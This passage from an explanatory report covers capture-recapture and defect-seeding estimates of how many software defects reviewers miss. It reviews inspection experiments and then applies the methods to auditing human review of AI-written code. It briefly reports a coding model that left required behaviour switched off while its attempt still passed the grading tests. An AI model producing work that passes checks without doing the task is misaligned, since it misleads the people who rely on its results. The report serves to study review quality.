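The estimate depends heavily on the cut-off. Of the 24 defects the four readers found, three or four readers found 6, and one or two readers found the other 18. With a cut-off of 50%, Mt gives about 6 for the first class and about 32 for the second, so the total rises from 28 to 38. With a cut-off of 40%, the second class contains only the 12 defects found by a single reader. With no overlap among those, Mt gives no finite estimate. The single-finder rule always creates a class like this, so it needs a number from another source, and Wohlin and colleagues' correction includes a factor based on experience.

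Runeson and Wohlin (1998), in *An Experimental Evaluation of an Experience-Based Capture-Recapture Method in Software Code Inspections*, showed how to set that factor from earlier data and tested it on C programs with between 16 and 35 defects. Their estimates were significantly better than those of plain Mt, which, oddly, was consistently too high this time. They attributed this to the reviewers having found nearly all the defects. That makes sense, because an estimate can't be lower than the number already found, so it can hardly be too low when almost nothing is missing. Few real reviews are that thorough, and the result is little guide to those that miss a third or half of the defects.

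### The NASA documents

Briand, El Emam and colleagues wrote in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (1997) that nobody had yet compared these estimates with a known number of defects in a real software document. They made the comparison with data from two experiments other researchers had run at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in 1994 and 1995 to compare reading techniques. The fuller account Briand's group published in 2000 is still the most detailed test of the method.

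About 25 software professionals took part. They read requirements documents of 16 to 27 pages, one for a cash machine, one for a parking garage and two for satellite ground-support software. The researchers changed some wording between the experiments, so Briand and colleagues counted the four documents as eight, each with 15 to 29 known defects. Six to eight people read each version alone, in their usual way, and held no meetings.

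Briand and colleagues recombined the readers' defect lists in every possible way to form teams of different sizes. A review with six readers, for example, yields 15 pairs, 20 trios and 15 teams of four. In all, they obtained 139 pairs, 211 trios, 195 teams of four and smaller numbers of larger teams, and they applied six estimators to each. To see how the estimators perform on documents with fewer defects, they also drew random subsets of 6 to 24 defects, about 200 for each size, and made estimates for those too.

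This produced thousands of estimates, but they all came from the same 25 or so people and four documents. Two trios that share two members will give similar estimates. Briand and colleagues therefore based their statistical tests on one median per document, leaving a sample of eight.

Most estimates were too low, and those for small teams were the least accurate. With two reviewers, the jackknife's median relative error was −52%, equivalent to estimating 14 defects in a document that has 29. With three, it was −27%, equivalent to estimating 21. Briand and colleagues considered a median error of more than 20% in either direction too large for practical use, and also rejected estimators that were occasionally far off. No estimator passed both tests with two or three reviewers. Chao's estimators had median errors closer to zero, but their individual estimates varied too much.

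With four or more reviewers, the models that allow for some defects being harder to find than others had median errors of between 5% and 16%, and adding a fifth or sixth reviewer made little difference. The usual advice to have at least four reviewers is based on these results. Briand and colleagues admit that the 20% limit was somewhat subjective, and they accept that three reviewers may be enough for a team that can show this in its own setting. They mention a study by Miller in which some models did reasonably well with three. For four or more, they recommend the jackknife.

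That recommendation reverses Vander Wiel and Votta's. In the NASA data, allowing for unequal difficulty improved the estimates significantly, while allowing for unequal skill added little. With two or three reviewers, Mt was less accurate than M0, which ignores both. The reviewers were all experienced professionals, so their skills may not have differed enough to matter. Allowing for unequal skill may matter more on a team that uses reviews to train junior engineers.

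The number of defects affected accuracy less than the number of readers did. Increasing the defects from 6 to 12 improved the estimates, especially with Chao's estimators, but increasing them from 12 to 24 made little difference. Walia and Carver (2008), in *The Effect of the Number of Defects on Estimates*, put the minimum needed for accurate estimates at between 10 and 23 defects, depending on the estimator. Even the lower figure seriously limits the method on platforms such as GitHub, where most pull requests probably contain fewer than ten defects.

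As with planted defects, a modest percentage error in the estimated total means a larger percentage error in the number missed. If four reviewers find 20 of 29 defects and the estimated total is 24, the estimate implies that 4 remain when 9 actually do.

The true totals in this test are also uncertain. The people who wrote the cash machine and parking garage documents had introduced the defects by accident, while the defects in the satellite documents were found during later development. The researchers put all of these defects back into the documents before the experiment, so the test used planted defects that were real in origin. The set also included only defects that somebody had once found, so the true underestimates were probably larger than the reported ones.

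### Rare extreme estimates

Chao's estimators had the smallest median errors in small teams, but a manager choosing an estimator should also consider the extreme errors. For one team of three reviewers, the largest error was +1,400%, which would mean estimating 225 defects in a document that had 15.

Chao's formula for unequal difficulty can jump like this because the number of defects with exactly two finders is in its denominator. Suppose three reviewers find 11 different defects, of which 10 have one finder and 1 has two. The estimate is 11 + 100/2, or 61. If a second reviewer had found one of those 10, the counts would be 9 and 2, and the estimate would fall by about half, to 11 + 81/4, or about 31. If no defect has exactly two finders, the formula gives no estimate, which happened in about 13% of the teams with fewer than four reviewers. The jackknife failed in 0.5% of those teams.

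Briand, El Emam and Freimut (1998) explain in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method* why a few extreme estimates matter so much. If an estimator is usually accurate but sometimes gives an extreme value, its user can't tell which kind of estimate they have and will most likely stop trusting any of them. An extreme overestimate also wastes effort by sending several people back to reread a document that may be nearly free of defects.

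One precaution is to calculate several estimates. Briand and colleagues suggest treating Chao's estimate with care if it is more than about 50% above the others, and comparing it with the defect density of past documents. Rong, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *A Method to Evaluate Estimates Produced by the Capture-Recapture Model*, still found that most estimators easily produce extreme estimates, and that very few studies had looked for ways to recognise them.

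### The detection profile

In 1998 Wohlin and Runeson proposed a method that avoids the models' assumptions about reviewers and defects. They count how many reviewers found each defect, plot the counts as bars in descending order, and fit a falling exponential curve to them. They extend the curve until the expected number of reviewers finding the next defect drops below one half. The estimate is the number of defects up to that point. In one example the curve starts at about five reviewers and falls by about 8% with each further defect. It is just above one half at the 26th defect and below it at the 27th, so the estimate is 26.

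The plot is easy to make in a spreadsheet and to explain to someone who has never heard of capture-recapture. It goes wrong when at least two reviewers found every recorded defect, because the plot then has no low bars to make the curve fall. Briand, El Emam and Freimut show a review that found 13 of 15 defects, all of them at least twice. The curve fits the bars closely but doesn't fall below one half until after about the 28th defect, so it gives an estimate of 15 missed defects instead of 2.

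Briand and his co-authors tried fitting a curve only if at least as many defects had one finder as had two, at least as many had two as had three, and so on, and fitting a straight line otherwise. This removed most of the extreme estimates, but the method was still no major improvement on the overlap models. A combination did better, using the profile if the curve or line fitted well (an R² above 0.8 and statistical significance at the 1% level) and the jackknife otherwise. With four or more reviewers, it was about as accurate as either method alone and gave no extreme estimates. However, they chose the rule after looking at plots of the same data that they then used to test it, which came from only two satellite documents in two versions each. The rule would need testing on other reviews before anyone relied on it.

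### The Karlsruhe criticism

In *Empirical Interval Estimates for the Defect Content After an Inspection* (2002), Frank Padberg concluded that both overlap estimates and detection profiles are too unreliable for practical use. His main complaint was that neither method shows how far a particular estimate can be trusted.

He supported this with estimates for 16 reviews from the NASA experiments, each done by six to eight people. The errors ranged from −67% to 0% with Mt and from −61% to +113% with the detection profile. His figures include the number of defects each review found, so one can calculate how many missed defects each method implied. The table gives totals for the four reviews of each document.

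| Document | Defects actually missed | Missed according to Mt | Missed according to the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash machine | 31 | 5 | 17 |
| Parking garage | 30 | 6 | 22 |
| Satellite software A | 20 | 1 | 18 |
| Satellite software B | 18 | 3 | 38 |
| All 16 reviews | 99 | 15 | 95 |

Mt's estimates implied 15 missed defects when there were 99, although every team was well above the four-reviewer threshold. Half of these reviews used perspective-based reading, in which readers specialise by taking different users' viewpoints. That should raise the estimate, yet in those eight reviews Mt implied 7 missed defects when there were 43. Easy defects evidently lowered the estimates much more than specialisation raised them.

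The detection profile's total of 95 looks very accurate only because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. In one review of satellite document A, reviewers found all 15 defects, but the profile estimated that 11 were left. In another, they found 6 of 18, and the profile estimated that 1 was left. A manager relying on these estimates would have had the first document reviewed again and passed the second with 12 defects still in it.

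Mt was exactly right in two of the 16 reviews and close in two more. Padberg calls these four results coincidental. In all four, the reviewers had found at least 13 of the 15 defects, and Mt's estimate tends to be not much larger than the number found.

Padberg did not include the jackknife, which Briand's group had recommended two years earlier. He says that the other overlap methods perform similarly, but in Briand's results the jackknife had noticeably lower median errors than Mt with four or more reviewers. The table is therefore fair evidence against Mt but weaker evidence against overlap estimates in general.

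### Correcting the estimates with past reviews

If an estimator is usually too low by about the same proportion, scaling it up should make it more accurate, and Briand and colleagues tried this. For each of the eight documents, they corrected the estimates using the median relative error from the other seven. For the jackknife with two reviewers, an error of −52% means multiplying the estimate by about 2.1.

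Over all the documents together, the median error was close to zero, and with three reviewers more than half of the corrected jackknife estimates were within 20% of the true number of defects. The results for individual documents were disappointing. Where the original estimate had been far too low, the corrected one was often still too low, and where the original had been about right, the corrected one was much too high.

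Suppose three documents each contain 30 defects, and two reviewers' lists give estimates of 10, 15 and 20. Multiplying by 2.1 gives 21, 32 and 42. The middle estimate is now nearly right, but the gap between the lowest and the highest has grown from 10 to 21. Multiplying estimates by a factor k multiplies the variance of their errors by k². For the jackknife with two reviewers, the measured variance rose by a factor of 3.7. The correction removes only the error that all documents share, and smaller teams need a larger multiplier, which increases the variance more. Any single correction factor for overlap estimates will have this problem unless the team's documents are very similar.

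Padberg's own method describes each past review by the catch rate of the whole team, sorted into five bands, and by how widely the individual readers' catch rates were spread. For a new review, he tries every possible total number of defects, works out which features the review would have had, and keeps the totals whose features were most common in the past. In one review of the cash machine document, six readers found 9, 7, 6, 13, 9 and 6 defects, with 23 different defects between them. If the total were 35, the team would have caught 66% and the individual readers between 17% and 37%, a common pattern in the past data. A total of 60 would imply 38% for the team, which was rare. The method estimated the total at 29 or anything from 33 to 38, and the true number was 30.

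For the eight reviews of the cash machine and parking garage documents, the lowest number in each range was off by an average of 6.6%, compared with 13.9% for the detection profile and 21.6% for Mt. For the satellite documents, past reviews varied so much that no total stood out, and Padberg discarded the estimates. He regards that as an advantage, and a method that sometimes gives no estimate does seem better than one that estimates 28 defects for a document with 15.

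The 6.6% error is less impressive than it looks. When Padberg left one review out, the remaining data still contained three other reviews of the same document. The two documents contained 30 and 28 defects by his count, so guessing 29 every time would have given an error of about 3.5%. He also tried the lowest, middle and highest number in each range and reported that the lowest worked best, which he could know only after seeing the true totals. To use the method, a team would also need records of its own past reviews with their true defect totals, which are slow to emerge.

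### Confidence intervals

Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002) partly answered Padberg's complaint, made the same year, that nobody could tell a good estimate from a bad one. In *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, they repeated an earlier evaluation with data from two newer experiments and examined when the intervals around the estimates can be trusted. Their results confirmed the earlier findings. They also compared the different orders of the jackknife, which only one previous study had done, and tested intervals based on the log-normal distribution, which nobody had tried on review data.

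A log-normal interval suits estimates of missed defects because its lower limit for the total can't fall below the number already found. For the four readers who found 24 different defects, the jackknife estimates 9 missed, with a standard error of about 4. The usual symmetric interval for the total is 33 plus or minus 8, or 25 to 41. The log-normal interval divides and multiplies the 9 by the same factor, about 2.3, which gives 4 to 21 missed defects and a total of 28 to 45. Its higher upper limit is useful because the serious error is to underestimate how many defects remain.

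As in error seeding, neither interval accounts for an estimator that is too low on average. If the jackknife tends to estimate 21 defects when there are 29, an interval around 21 may not include 29.

### Later tests and the lack of practical use

A 2004 survey by Ahrefors and colleagues sorted papers from the method's first ten years in software into theory, evaluation and application. Biostatisticians had already done most of the theory. Most of the work in software engineering was evaluation, and a majority of those studies recommended the jackknife. The field lacked experience of applying the method, so there was little evidence on what happens when a project relies on an overlap estimate to decide whether code is ready. To encourage people to try the method, the survey offers a review process with decision points based on the estimates.

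Two studies challenged the jackknife's lead. *The effect of the number of inspectors on the defect estimates* (2008) used data from 73 inspectors, several times as many as in the NASA experiments. It found that estimators based on sample coverage were better suited to software reviews, and calculated how many inspectors each estimator needs to come within 5% to 20% of the true number of defects. *Investigation of the Effect of the Number of Inspectors* (2012), from North Dakota State University, similarly found that sample-coverage estimators needed the fewest inspectors across teams of varying size and type.

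The sample coverage method starts with the share of findings that only one reader made. The four readers reported 44 findings, and 12 of these (27%) were defects that nobody else found. The method therefore estimates that the defects already found account for about 73% of the total chance of detection. Dividing the 24 defects found by 0.73 gives an estimate of 33 defects in all. A correction for some defects being harder to find than others then raises that estimate. The method needs only the table that the coordinator already keeps, so there is little reason not to calculate it alongside the jackknife.

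Walia and Carver's replication, *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects* (2008), used defects that students had made themselves instead of reintroduced ones. The students had written the requirements documents for a final project course and later built software from them. The estimates were too low after one inspection, as in most earlier tests, and too high after a second inspection of the same documents. Letting both readers and defects vary in the model, rather than only one of them, again brought no significant improvement. Walia and Carver judged the estimates useful for deciding whether to inspect a document again.

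Here too, the "actual" number could include only defects that somebody eventually found. The estimates after one inspection may therefore have been further below the true number than they seemed, and some of the apparent excess in the estimates after two may have been real defects that nobody found.

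## Measuring what people miss when they review AI-generated code

The inspectors in those experiments read documents that people had written. AI-generated code may contain a different mix of defects, and people may review it more or less carefully, so a team can't assume that its catch rate for colleagues' code still holds. The team can measure the rate again by planting defects in AI-written changes. Choosing those defects well requires knowing what mistakes current models make.

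### What coding models get wrong

In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models show their full reasoning, so the researchers could compare what a model wrote about a task with the facts. Each model attempted the same 100 programming tasks, and an AI checker examined 76,537 statements from the models' reasoning. It rejected 5.5% of statements about what the task required, 13.5% of those about how the existing code behaved, and 14.7% of those about whether a planned fix would work.

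The models seldom invented functions or files. Of the false statements the researchers confirmed by hand, only 11.3% referred to something wrong or nonexistent, while a third misstated what existing code did. In one task, DeepSeek-V3.2 added a method to check the settings for Redis, a data store, on the false assumption that the program would call it when loading them. The loader checks only the top-level sections, so the method never ran and the program accepted invalid settings. A reviewer would find nothing wrong in the method itself and may never open the loader, where the evidence of the defect is.

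When the models misread a requirement, they usually applied it to more or fewer cases than the task intended. In one task, Qwen3.8 interpreted the requirement as only making a command parser accept a new argument, and it left the feature itself switched off by default. The grading tests didn't cover the missing behavior, so the attempt counted as a success.

The 5.5% is probably low for everyday work, because the benchmark's tasks specify the required behavior in detail, while many real requests are only a sentence or two. False statements are much more common than defects. In the failed attempts, only about one false statement in 26 led to a defect in the final code, but Wang and colleagues traced two thirds of the 188 failures to at least one false statement.

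Older models made similar mistakes. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) classified 333 bugs from models such as Codex. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that the most common types among them were misreading the request and leaving out unusual cases, and that people considered these the hardest to identify.

Security flaws need their own category. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites tests in which 45% of AI-written samples failed security checks, with no improvement in newer and larger models. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, compared code written by people and by three models, and found more high-risk vulnerabilities in the models' code. These figures describe code as the model produced it. If a team runs a security scanner before review, its reviewers will have fewer flaws to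 find, and the remaining ones will probably be harder to find.

### What reviewers let through

Some of these defects survive review. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) tracked pull requests from AI agents and people that were merged into popular open-source projects in 2025. It looked for later changes that corrected a merged one within 30 days, and human annotators and an AI judge confirmed each match. Of 4,505 merged agent changes, 4.5% needed such a fix. In a stricter comparison that covered the same months and adjusted for differences between projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's.

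The 4.5% undercounts escaped defects. The median defect in the data set of 212 repaired changes described earlier took 88 days to repair, so a 30-day window probably leaves out more than half. The comparison with people is more informative, but it has two possible explanations. The agents' changes may have contained 1.6 times as many defects, with reviewers catching the same share, or they may have contained no more defects than people's changes, with reviewers catching a smaller share. If the catch rate fell from 70% to 52%, for example, the share missed would rise from 30% to 48%, which is also 1.6 times as many. Planting defects can distinguish these explanations because it measures the catch rate directly.

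Many of these changes may have had no human reviewer. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no recorded human review. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that projects accepted 83.8% of agents' pull requests and 91.0% of people's, and that most went in without revision. Most rejections had causes other than bad code, such as another developer having already made the change. Acceptance is therefore a poor measure of quality. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran an automatic analyzer over 1,210 bug fixes that agents had written and projects had merged. The analyzer found fewer bugs than instances of untidy code, but the bugs were often severe.

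*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving an AI-written change than a human-written one. If still uncertain about a change, 43.9% would block approval when it was AI-written and 19.4% when it was human-written. The survey did not compare these stated intentions with what the respondents actually approved.

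Controlled experiments give a more direct measure, though few of them use AI-written code. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 issues in small Java and Python programs, most of them from public code collections, and had 29 developers review the programs. The reviewers found a median of 50% of the issues. This is only a rough estimate of how many defects reviewers catch, because between two thirds and three quarters of the issues were problems such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, which don't make a program misbehave.

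In the same experiment, some developers started from a review written by ChatGPT, which on average already listed 42% of the planted issues. Their median was also 50%. Together they commented on 371 different lines, while those who started from scratch commented on 484, so ChatGPT's review seems to have narrowed where they looked. A team that gives its reviewers an AI-written review should record which reviewers had one, because an audit of their reviews measures the person and the tool together. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's comments only after the reviewer has submitted their own.

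Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions. Labeling a revision as written by an AI or by a person had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. A team that tests its reviewers on simple examples will therefore probably overestimate how many defects they catch in its real changes.

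### OpenAI's inserted bugs

The closest precedent for planting defects in AI-written code is *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI wanted to help the contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers notice more errors, so the researchers trained a model called CriticGPT to point out bugs in ChatGPT's code. To get code with known bugs, they paid contractors to insert subtle ones into ChatGPT's answers. After each edit, the contractor described the bug as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers also asked the contractors to check that a critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably subtler.

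Contractors then reviewed the altered code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took a median of about 50 minutes per example. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

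McAleese and colleagues compared the inserted bugs with bugs that ChatGPT had made unprompted and that a contractor had noticed during normal rating. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to catch. Pădurean and colleagues found the reverse among students, who dealt with injected defects far more easily than natural ones. The difference comes from how OpenAI collected its two sets. A person had already caught every natural bug in the comparison, while the contractors had made the inserted ones harder for a critic to catch. Neither set shows how hard ChatGPT's average bug was to find, so an estimate based on the inserted bugs could have been too high or too low. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the inserted bugs differed considerably from the model's natural errors.

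A side experiment bears on whether a second human reader is a good check. The researchers ran CriticGPT on answers, most of them not code, that one contractor had rated flawless. Where CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors who read its report agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When a second contractor rated answers already rated flawless without such a report, only 6% received a rating that low. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable because the groups of answers differed, but people working alone clearly missed many problems that they accepted as real once CriticGPT pointed them out.

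The models in this study are long out of date, and the code snippets were short, unlike modern pull requests with many files. The procedure is still useful, especially writing down each bug as a review comment when inserting it, which defines in advance what counts as catching it.

### One quarter's audit

Suppose a team merges 400 AI-written changes in a quarter, and a person reviews each one. Someone who isn't a reviewer plants 40 defects, at most one per change. Half are slips, such as a wrong constant or a loop that stops one record early. The other half are requirement errors, where the code does something sensible that isn't what the task asked for, such as handling refunds only for whole orders when the task also covered partial ones. Reviewers catch 22 of the 40 planted defects and also find 66 real ones. The estimated total is 66 × 40/22, or 120 real defects, which means reviewers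 missed an estimated 54.

| | Planted | Caught | Catch rate | Real defects found | Estimated total | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 20 | 16 | 80% | 48 | 60 | 12 |
| Requirement errors | 20 | 6 | 30% | 18 | 60 | 42 |
| Together | 40 | 22 | 55% | 66 | 120 | 54 |

If the planter had used only slips, reviewers would have caught about 80% of them, and the estimated total would have been 66/0.8, or about 83 defects. The team would believe that reviewers missed 17 defects when they had missed 54. Audits are likely to underestimate missed defects in this way because slips are much easier to plant. A program can generate hundreds of them by mutation, but planting a requirement error takes someone who understands the task.

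The 80% and 30% are invented, but a gap of this kind is plausible. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one textbook bug, such as an error in the leap-year rule, in each of five short functions, and AI reviewers caught every one. In another set, each function broke a convention of its field, for instance by dividing an insurance premium by a fixed 365 days when the rule called for the actual number of days. The share of reviews that caught these bugs ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the function. The reviewers were not people and the functions were few, so this supports the direction of the gap but not its size.

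The pooled estimate agrees with the separate ones here only because the planted and real defects are both half slips and half requirement errors. If the 66 real findings had been 30 slips and 36 requirement errors, the separate estimates would have totaled about 158. A team that uses separate estimates has to sort its real findings by type, which takes a few minutes per defect and leads to some disagreement.

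Chance adds considerable uncertainty. The 95% interval for 22 caught out of 40 runs from 40% to 69%, which gives a total of 95 to 166 real defects, with 29 to 100 missed. Most of the uncertainty comes from requirement errors. With 6 out of 20 caught, their total could be anywhere from 35 to 124. Planting more of the defects that reviewers find hard helps a little. With 10 slips and 30 requirement errors, the standard error of the combined total falls by a little under a tenth. The team must then use the separate estimates, because the pooled ratio would be about 17 caught out of 40, giving a total of 155.

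The estimate also covers only changes that somebody reviews. If the team merges some AI-written changes unread, as many open-source projects seem to, their defects are not part of the 120. The planter can include these changes by choosing where to plant defects before anyone assigns reviewers. A planted defect in a change that nobody opened then correctly counts as missed.

### Changes with one defect or none

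This arithmetic doesn't work on a single pull request. With 120 real defects scattered at random over 400 changes, about 296 changes have none, 89 have one and 15 have more. If the reviewer catches the one defect planted in a change and finds nothing else, the estimate for that change is zero. If the reviewer misses it, the formula divides by zero, which would happen in 18 of the 40 changes in the example.

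Averaging the estimates for each change doesn't solve the problem, because nearly half the changes don't have one. The team has to total the planted defects, the planted defects caught and the real defects found over the whole quarter, then calculate a single estimate from those totals. That estimate describes the quarter's reviews as a group, so it can't show whether a particular change was free of defects.

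A pooled estimate also depends on where the planter puts the defects. Suppose 300 of the 400 changes are small and contain 40 real defects, and reviewers catch 80% of them. The other 100 changes are large and contain 80 real defects, and reviewers catch 42.5% of those. Reviewers then find 32 and 34 real defects, again 66 in all. If the planter puts one defect in each of 40 changes picked at random, about 30 of those changes will be small and 10 large. Reviewers will catch about 28 of the planted defects, so the estimate will be 66 × 40/28, or about 94, when the true total is 120.

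Planting defects in proportion to the number of changed lines would put more of them in large changes, where more of the real defects are. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found evidence for this pattern in real defects, although they measured size by commits, the separate saved steps that make up a pull request. Within a project, an agent's change with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix.

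Pooling more changes doesn't remove the need to plant defects. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (Gadrich and Katriel, 2017) shows that however many items one inspector covers, the counts give only the number of defects present multiplied by the catch rate, just as a single list of findings does. The team's reviewers found 66 defects in 400 changes, or 0.165 per change. Reviewing another 4,000 changes would make that figure more precise but wouldn't separate the number of defects per change from the catch rate.

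With two inspectors, Gadrich and Katriel can separate the average number of defects per item from the inspectors' catch rates, even if nobody has matched the inspectors' findings. If both read every item, their counts tend to be high on the same items, because those items contain more defects. The covariance of the two counts, a measure of how far they rise and fall together, equals the average number of defects multiplied by both catch rates. Dividing the product of the two average counts by the covariance therefore gives the average number of defects. In Gadrich and Katriel's simulation of items with an average of 10 defects, the estimate's standard deviation was 2.5 after 100 items and 1.0 after 500.

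For the team's 400 changes, with two readers who each catch 55% of defects, their formula gives a standard error of about 16% of the total. That is about as precise as planting 40 defects, but someone would have to review every change a second time. The method also assumes defects fall on changes at random, but large changes break that assumption. With the mixture of small and large changes above, it would estimate about 99 defects instead of 120. Matching the readers' findings, as in ordinary capture-recapture, uses more of the information in two sets of reviews.

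### Reviewers who know about the audit

Labeling code as AI-generated can change how reviewers read it. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labeled some passages as AI-generated. Reviewers looked longer at the labeled passages, up to 60% longer where the code was more complex, although 20 of the 32 said they judged labeled and unlabeled code by the same criteria. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't count how many reviewers found them, so it isn't clear whether the extra time helped reviewers find more faults.

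Knowing about an audit may affect reviewers more than a label does. Students in the study by Pădurean and colleagues were told beforehand that the model was likely to make mistakes and that they should read its code carefully. Reviewers who know that this week's changes contain planted defects are in much the same position.

Such extra care leaves the estimate for the audited quarter intact but makes the measured catch rate a poor guide to other quarters. Suppose reviewers catch 55% of defects during the audit and 40% the rest of the year. In the next quarter they again find 66 real defects. The audit's rate implies 120 defects, 54 of them missed, but there are actually 165, with 99 missed.

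The best remedy is to plant defects continuously instead of during an audit period. The team announces once that some changes will contain planted defects from now on, and the planter adds about three a week. Reviewers then have no audit period in which to be especially careful, and if the practice makes them permanently more careful, the measured rate includes that effect.

Planting defects also makes them more common, which can itself raise the catch rate. Psychologists who study searches such as luggage screening find that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In the example, 40 planted defects raise the number per change modestly, from 0.3 to 0.4. If the code had contained only 20 real defects, the same 40 would have tripled the total. With a catch rate of 55%, reviewers would then have found a defect in about one change in 12, instead of one in 36. A team whose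 code has few real defects should therefore plant fewer. If this team kept planted defects to a third of the expected real ones, it would plant about 7 a quarter and take nearly a year and a half to reach 40, by which time the reviewers, the code and the AI model may all have changed.

A planted defect can also distract reviewers, who may feel the job is done once they find it and stop looking for others. The effect is small if each change has at most one planted defect and most have none. Reviewers would normally find three or four real defects in total across the 22 changes where they caught the planted one. Missing all of them would lower the estimate from 120 to about 113.

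### Planted defects that look out of place

Reviewers could learn to spot planted defects that look different from the surrounding code. McAleese and colleagues tested for this by training classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models did poorly, and larger ones did steadily better. People are probably less sensitive to style. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a laboratory study in which 28 developers were unreliable at recognizing machine-generated code without help. That study used short fragments, but it suggests that reviewers won't recognize one hand-edited line in an AI's code by its style.

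A coding agent often writes the tests and the description of a change as well as the code, and when it misreads a requirement, all three usually contain the same mistake. If someone instead seeds a defect by altering only the code in a correct change, the description still states the right behavior. A reviewer can catch that defect by comparing the description with the code, but the comparison wouldn't reveal a misreading that appears in both.

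One way around this is to plant the mistake in the request. The experimenter deletes a clause from the task, such as the one about partial refunds, and has the usual model write the whole change from the shortened version. The reviewer gets the change and the original task. Nothing in the code, tests or description then reveals the omission, as with a real requirement error. Someone still has to check that the model didn't handle partial refunds anyway.

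Repetition is another risk when a model plants the defects. Pădurean and colleagues had the model that wrote the students' programs add the defects too, which keeps the style consistent. On the simplest task, counting the negative numbers in a list, it inserted about 940 defects, of which only 104 were distinct. A program that short can only be broken in so many ways, but a model asked for 40 defects in longer code may also repeat a few kinds. Reviewers who keep seeing the same kind of defect, such as a swapped comparison, will start looking for it.

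A coding agent that can still write to the branch may notice a planted defect and repair it before the review begins, which human authors rarely do. Whoever plants the defect should save the exact version that reviewers read and confirm afterwards that the defect was still in it. Counting a defect as missed when it had already been repaired would make the catch rate too low.

### New models

Teams change models often, and a new model can change the mix of defects without anybody noticing. Wang and colleagues compared two generations in each of two model families. Qwen3.8 solved 61 of the 100 tasks, while Qwen3.6, released less than four months earlier, solved 44. But 12.0% of the newer model's statements about its tasks were false, up from 9.8%, mostly because it reasoned much more about how existing code behaved, where mistakes are common. The newer DeepSeek model also solved more tasks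 than its predecessor, but its share of false statements fell from 13.3% to 10.1%.

Suppose the team in the example switches to a model that makes half as many slips but just as many requirement errors, so the next quarter's code has 30 slips and 60 requirement errors. Reviewers catch the same share of each type as before, so they find 24 slips and 18 requirement errors, or 42 of the 90 defects. Using last quarter's catch rate of 55%, the team would estimate that the code had about 76 defects and that reviewers missed 34, when they actually missed 48. The overall catch rate has dropped to 47% because a smaller share of the defects are easy to catch, but a manager who sees only that number might blame the reviewers.

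Estimates that use a separate catch rate for each defect type are more reliable after a change of model than estimates that use a single rate, since 24/0.8 plus 18/0.3 still gives 90. They will also be wrong if the new model's requirement errors are subtler than the old one's. It makes sense to record which model wrote each change and to restart the count of planted and caught defects after a major switch, even though the first few months will then have too few defects for a reliable estimate.

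Reviewers' habits also change over time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that labels marking AI-written code may lose their effect when nearly every change has one. The extra time that Khojah and colleagues measured may not last in a team that sees these labels constantly.

### Deceiving colleagues and wasting their time

Planting defects means giving colleagues code known to be faulty and letting them believe it is genuine. Some will feel trapped, and their suspicion of whoever planted the defects can spread to everyone who submits code. In one precedent, Linux kernel maintainers barred contributions from the University of Minnesota in 2021 after researchers there submitted deliberately flawed patches without telling them.

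Much of the harm in that case came from the lack of consent. A team can agree beforehand to have defects planted, with only the planter knowing which changes contain them. The planter can tell each reviewer about the planted defects, including any they missed, as soon as the review is finished, when the reviewer is most likely to learn from them. The planter should also tell the person who prompted the AI and submitted the change, who would otherwise have to answer for a mistake that neither they nor the model made.

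Reviewers will worry most that the results will end up in their performance reviews. The team should promise to report only totals. Individual scores are nearly meaningless anyway, and a manager who used them to praise or warn people would mostly be responding to luck. If ten people each review four of the 40 planted defects and every one of them has a true catch rate of 55%, each has about a one in eleven chance of catching all four and a one in 25 chance of catching none.

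Reviewers read the audited changes anyway, so their only extra work is to report the planted defects they catch. At ten minutes each, the 22 in the example take less than four hours in a quarter. Preparing the defects takes longer. If the planter needs half an hour to write and check each one, 40 take 20 hours. In a separate exercise, 40 examples would take each reader more than 33 hours at the 50 minutes per example that OpenAI's contractors took, and the result would describe their behavior in an exercise rather than in normal review.

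Planted defects take some attention away from real ones, and reviewers can find it irritating to end up discussing an invented bug. Whoever planted the defect can limit this by watching the comments and stepping in as soon as someone reports it, before the submitter or an AI agent starts to fix it. Teams that still find the practice unacceptable can get some of the same information without deceiving anyone by having a second reader look for real defects in a sample of changes.

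## Treating several AI reviewers as independent readers

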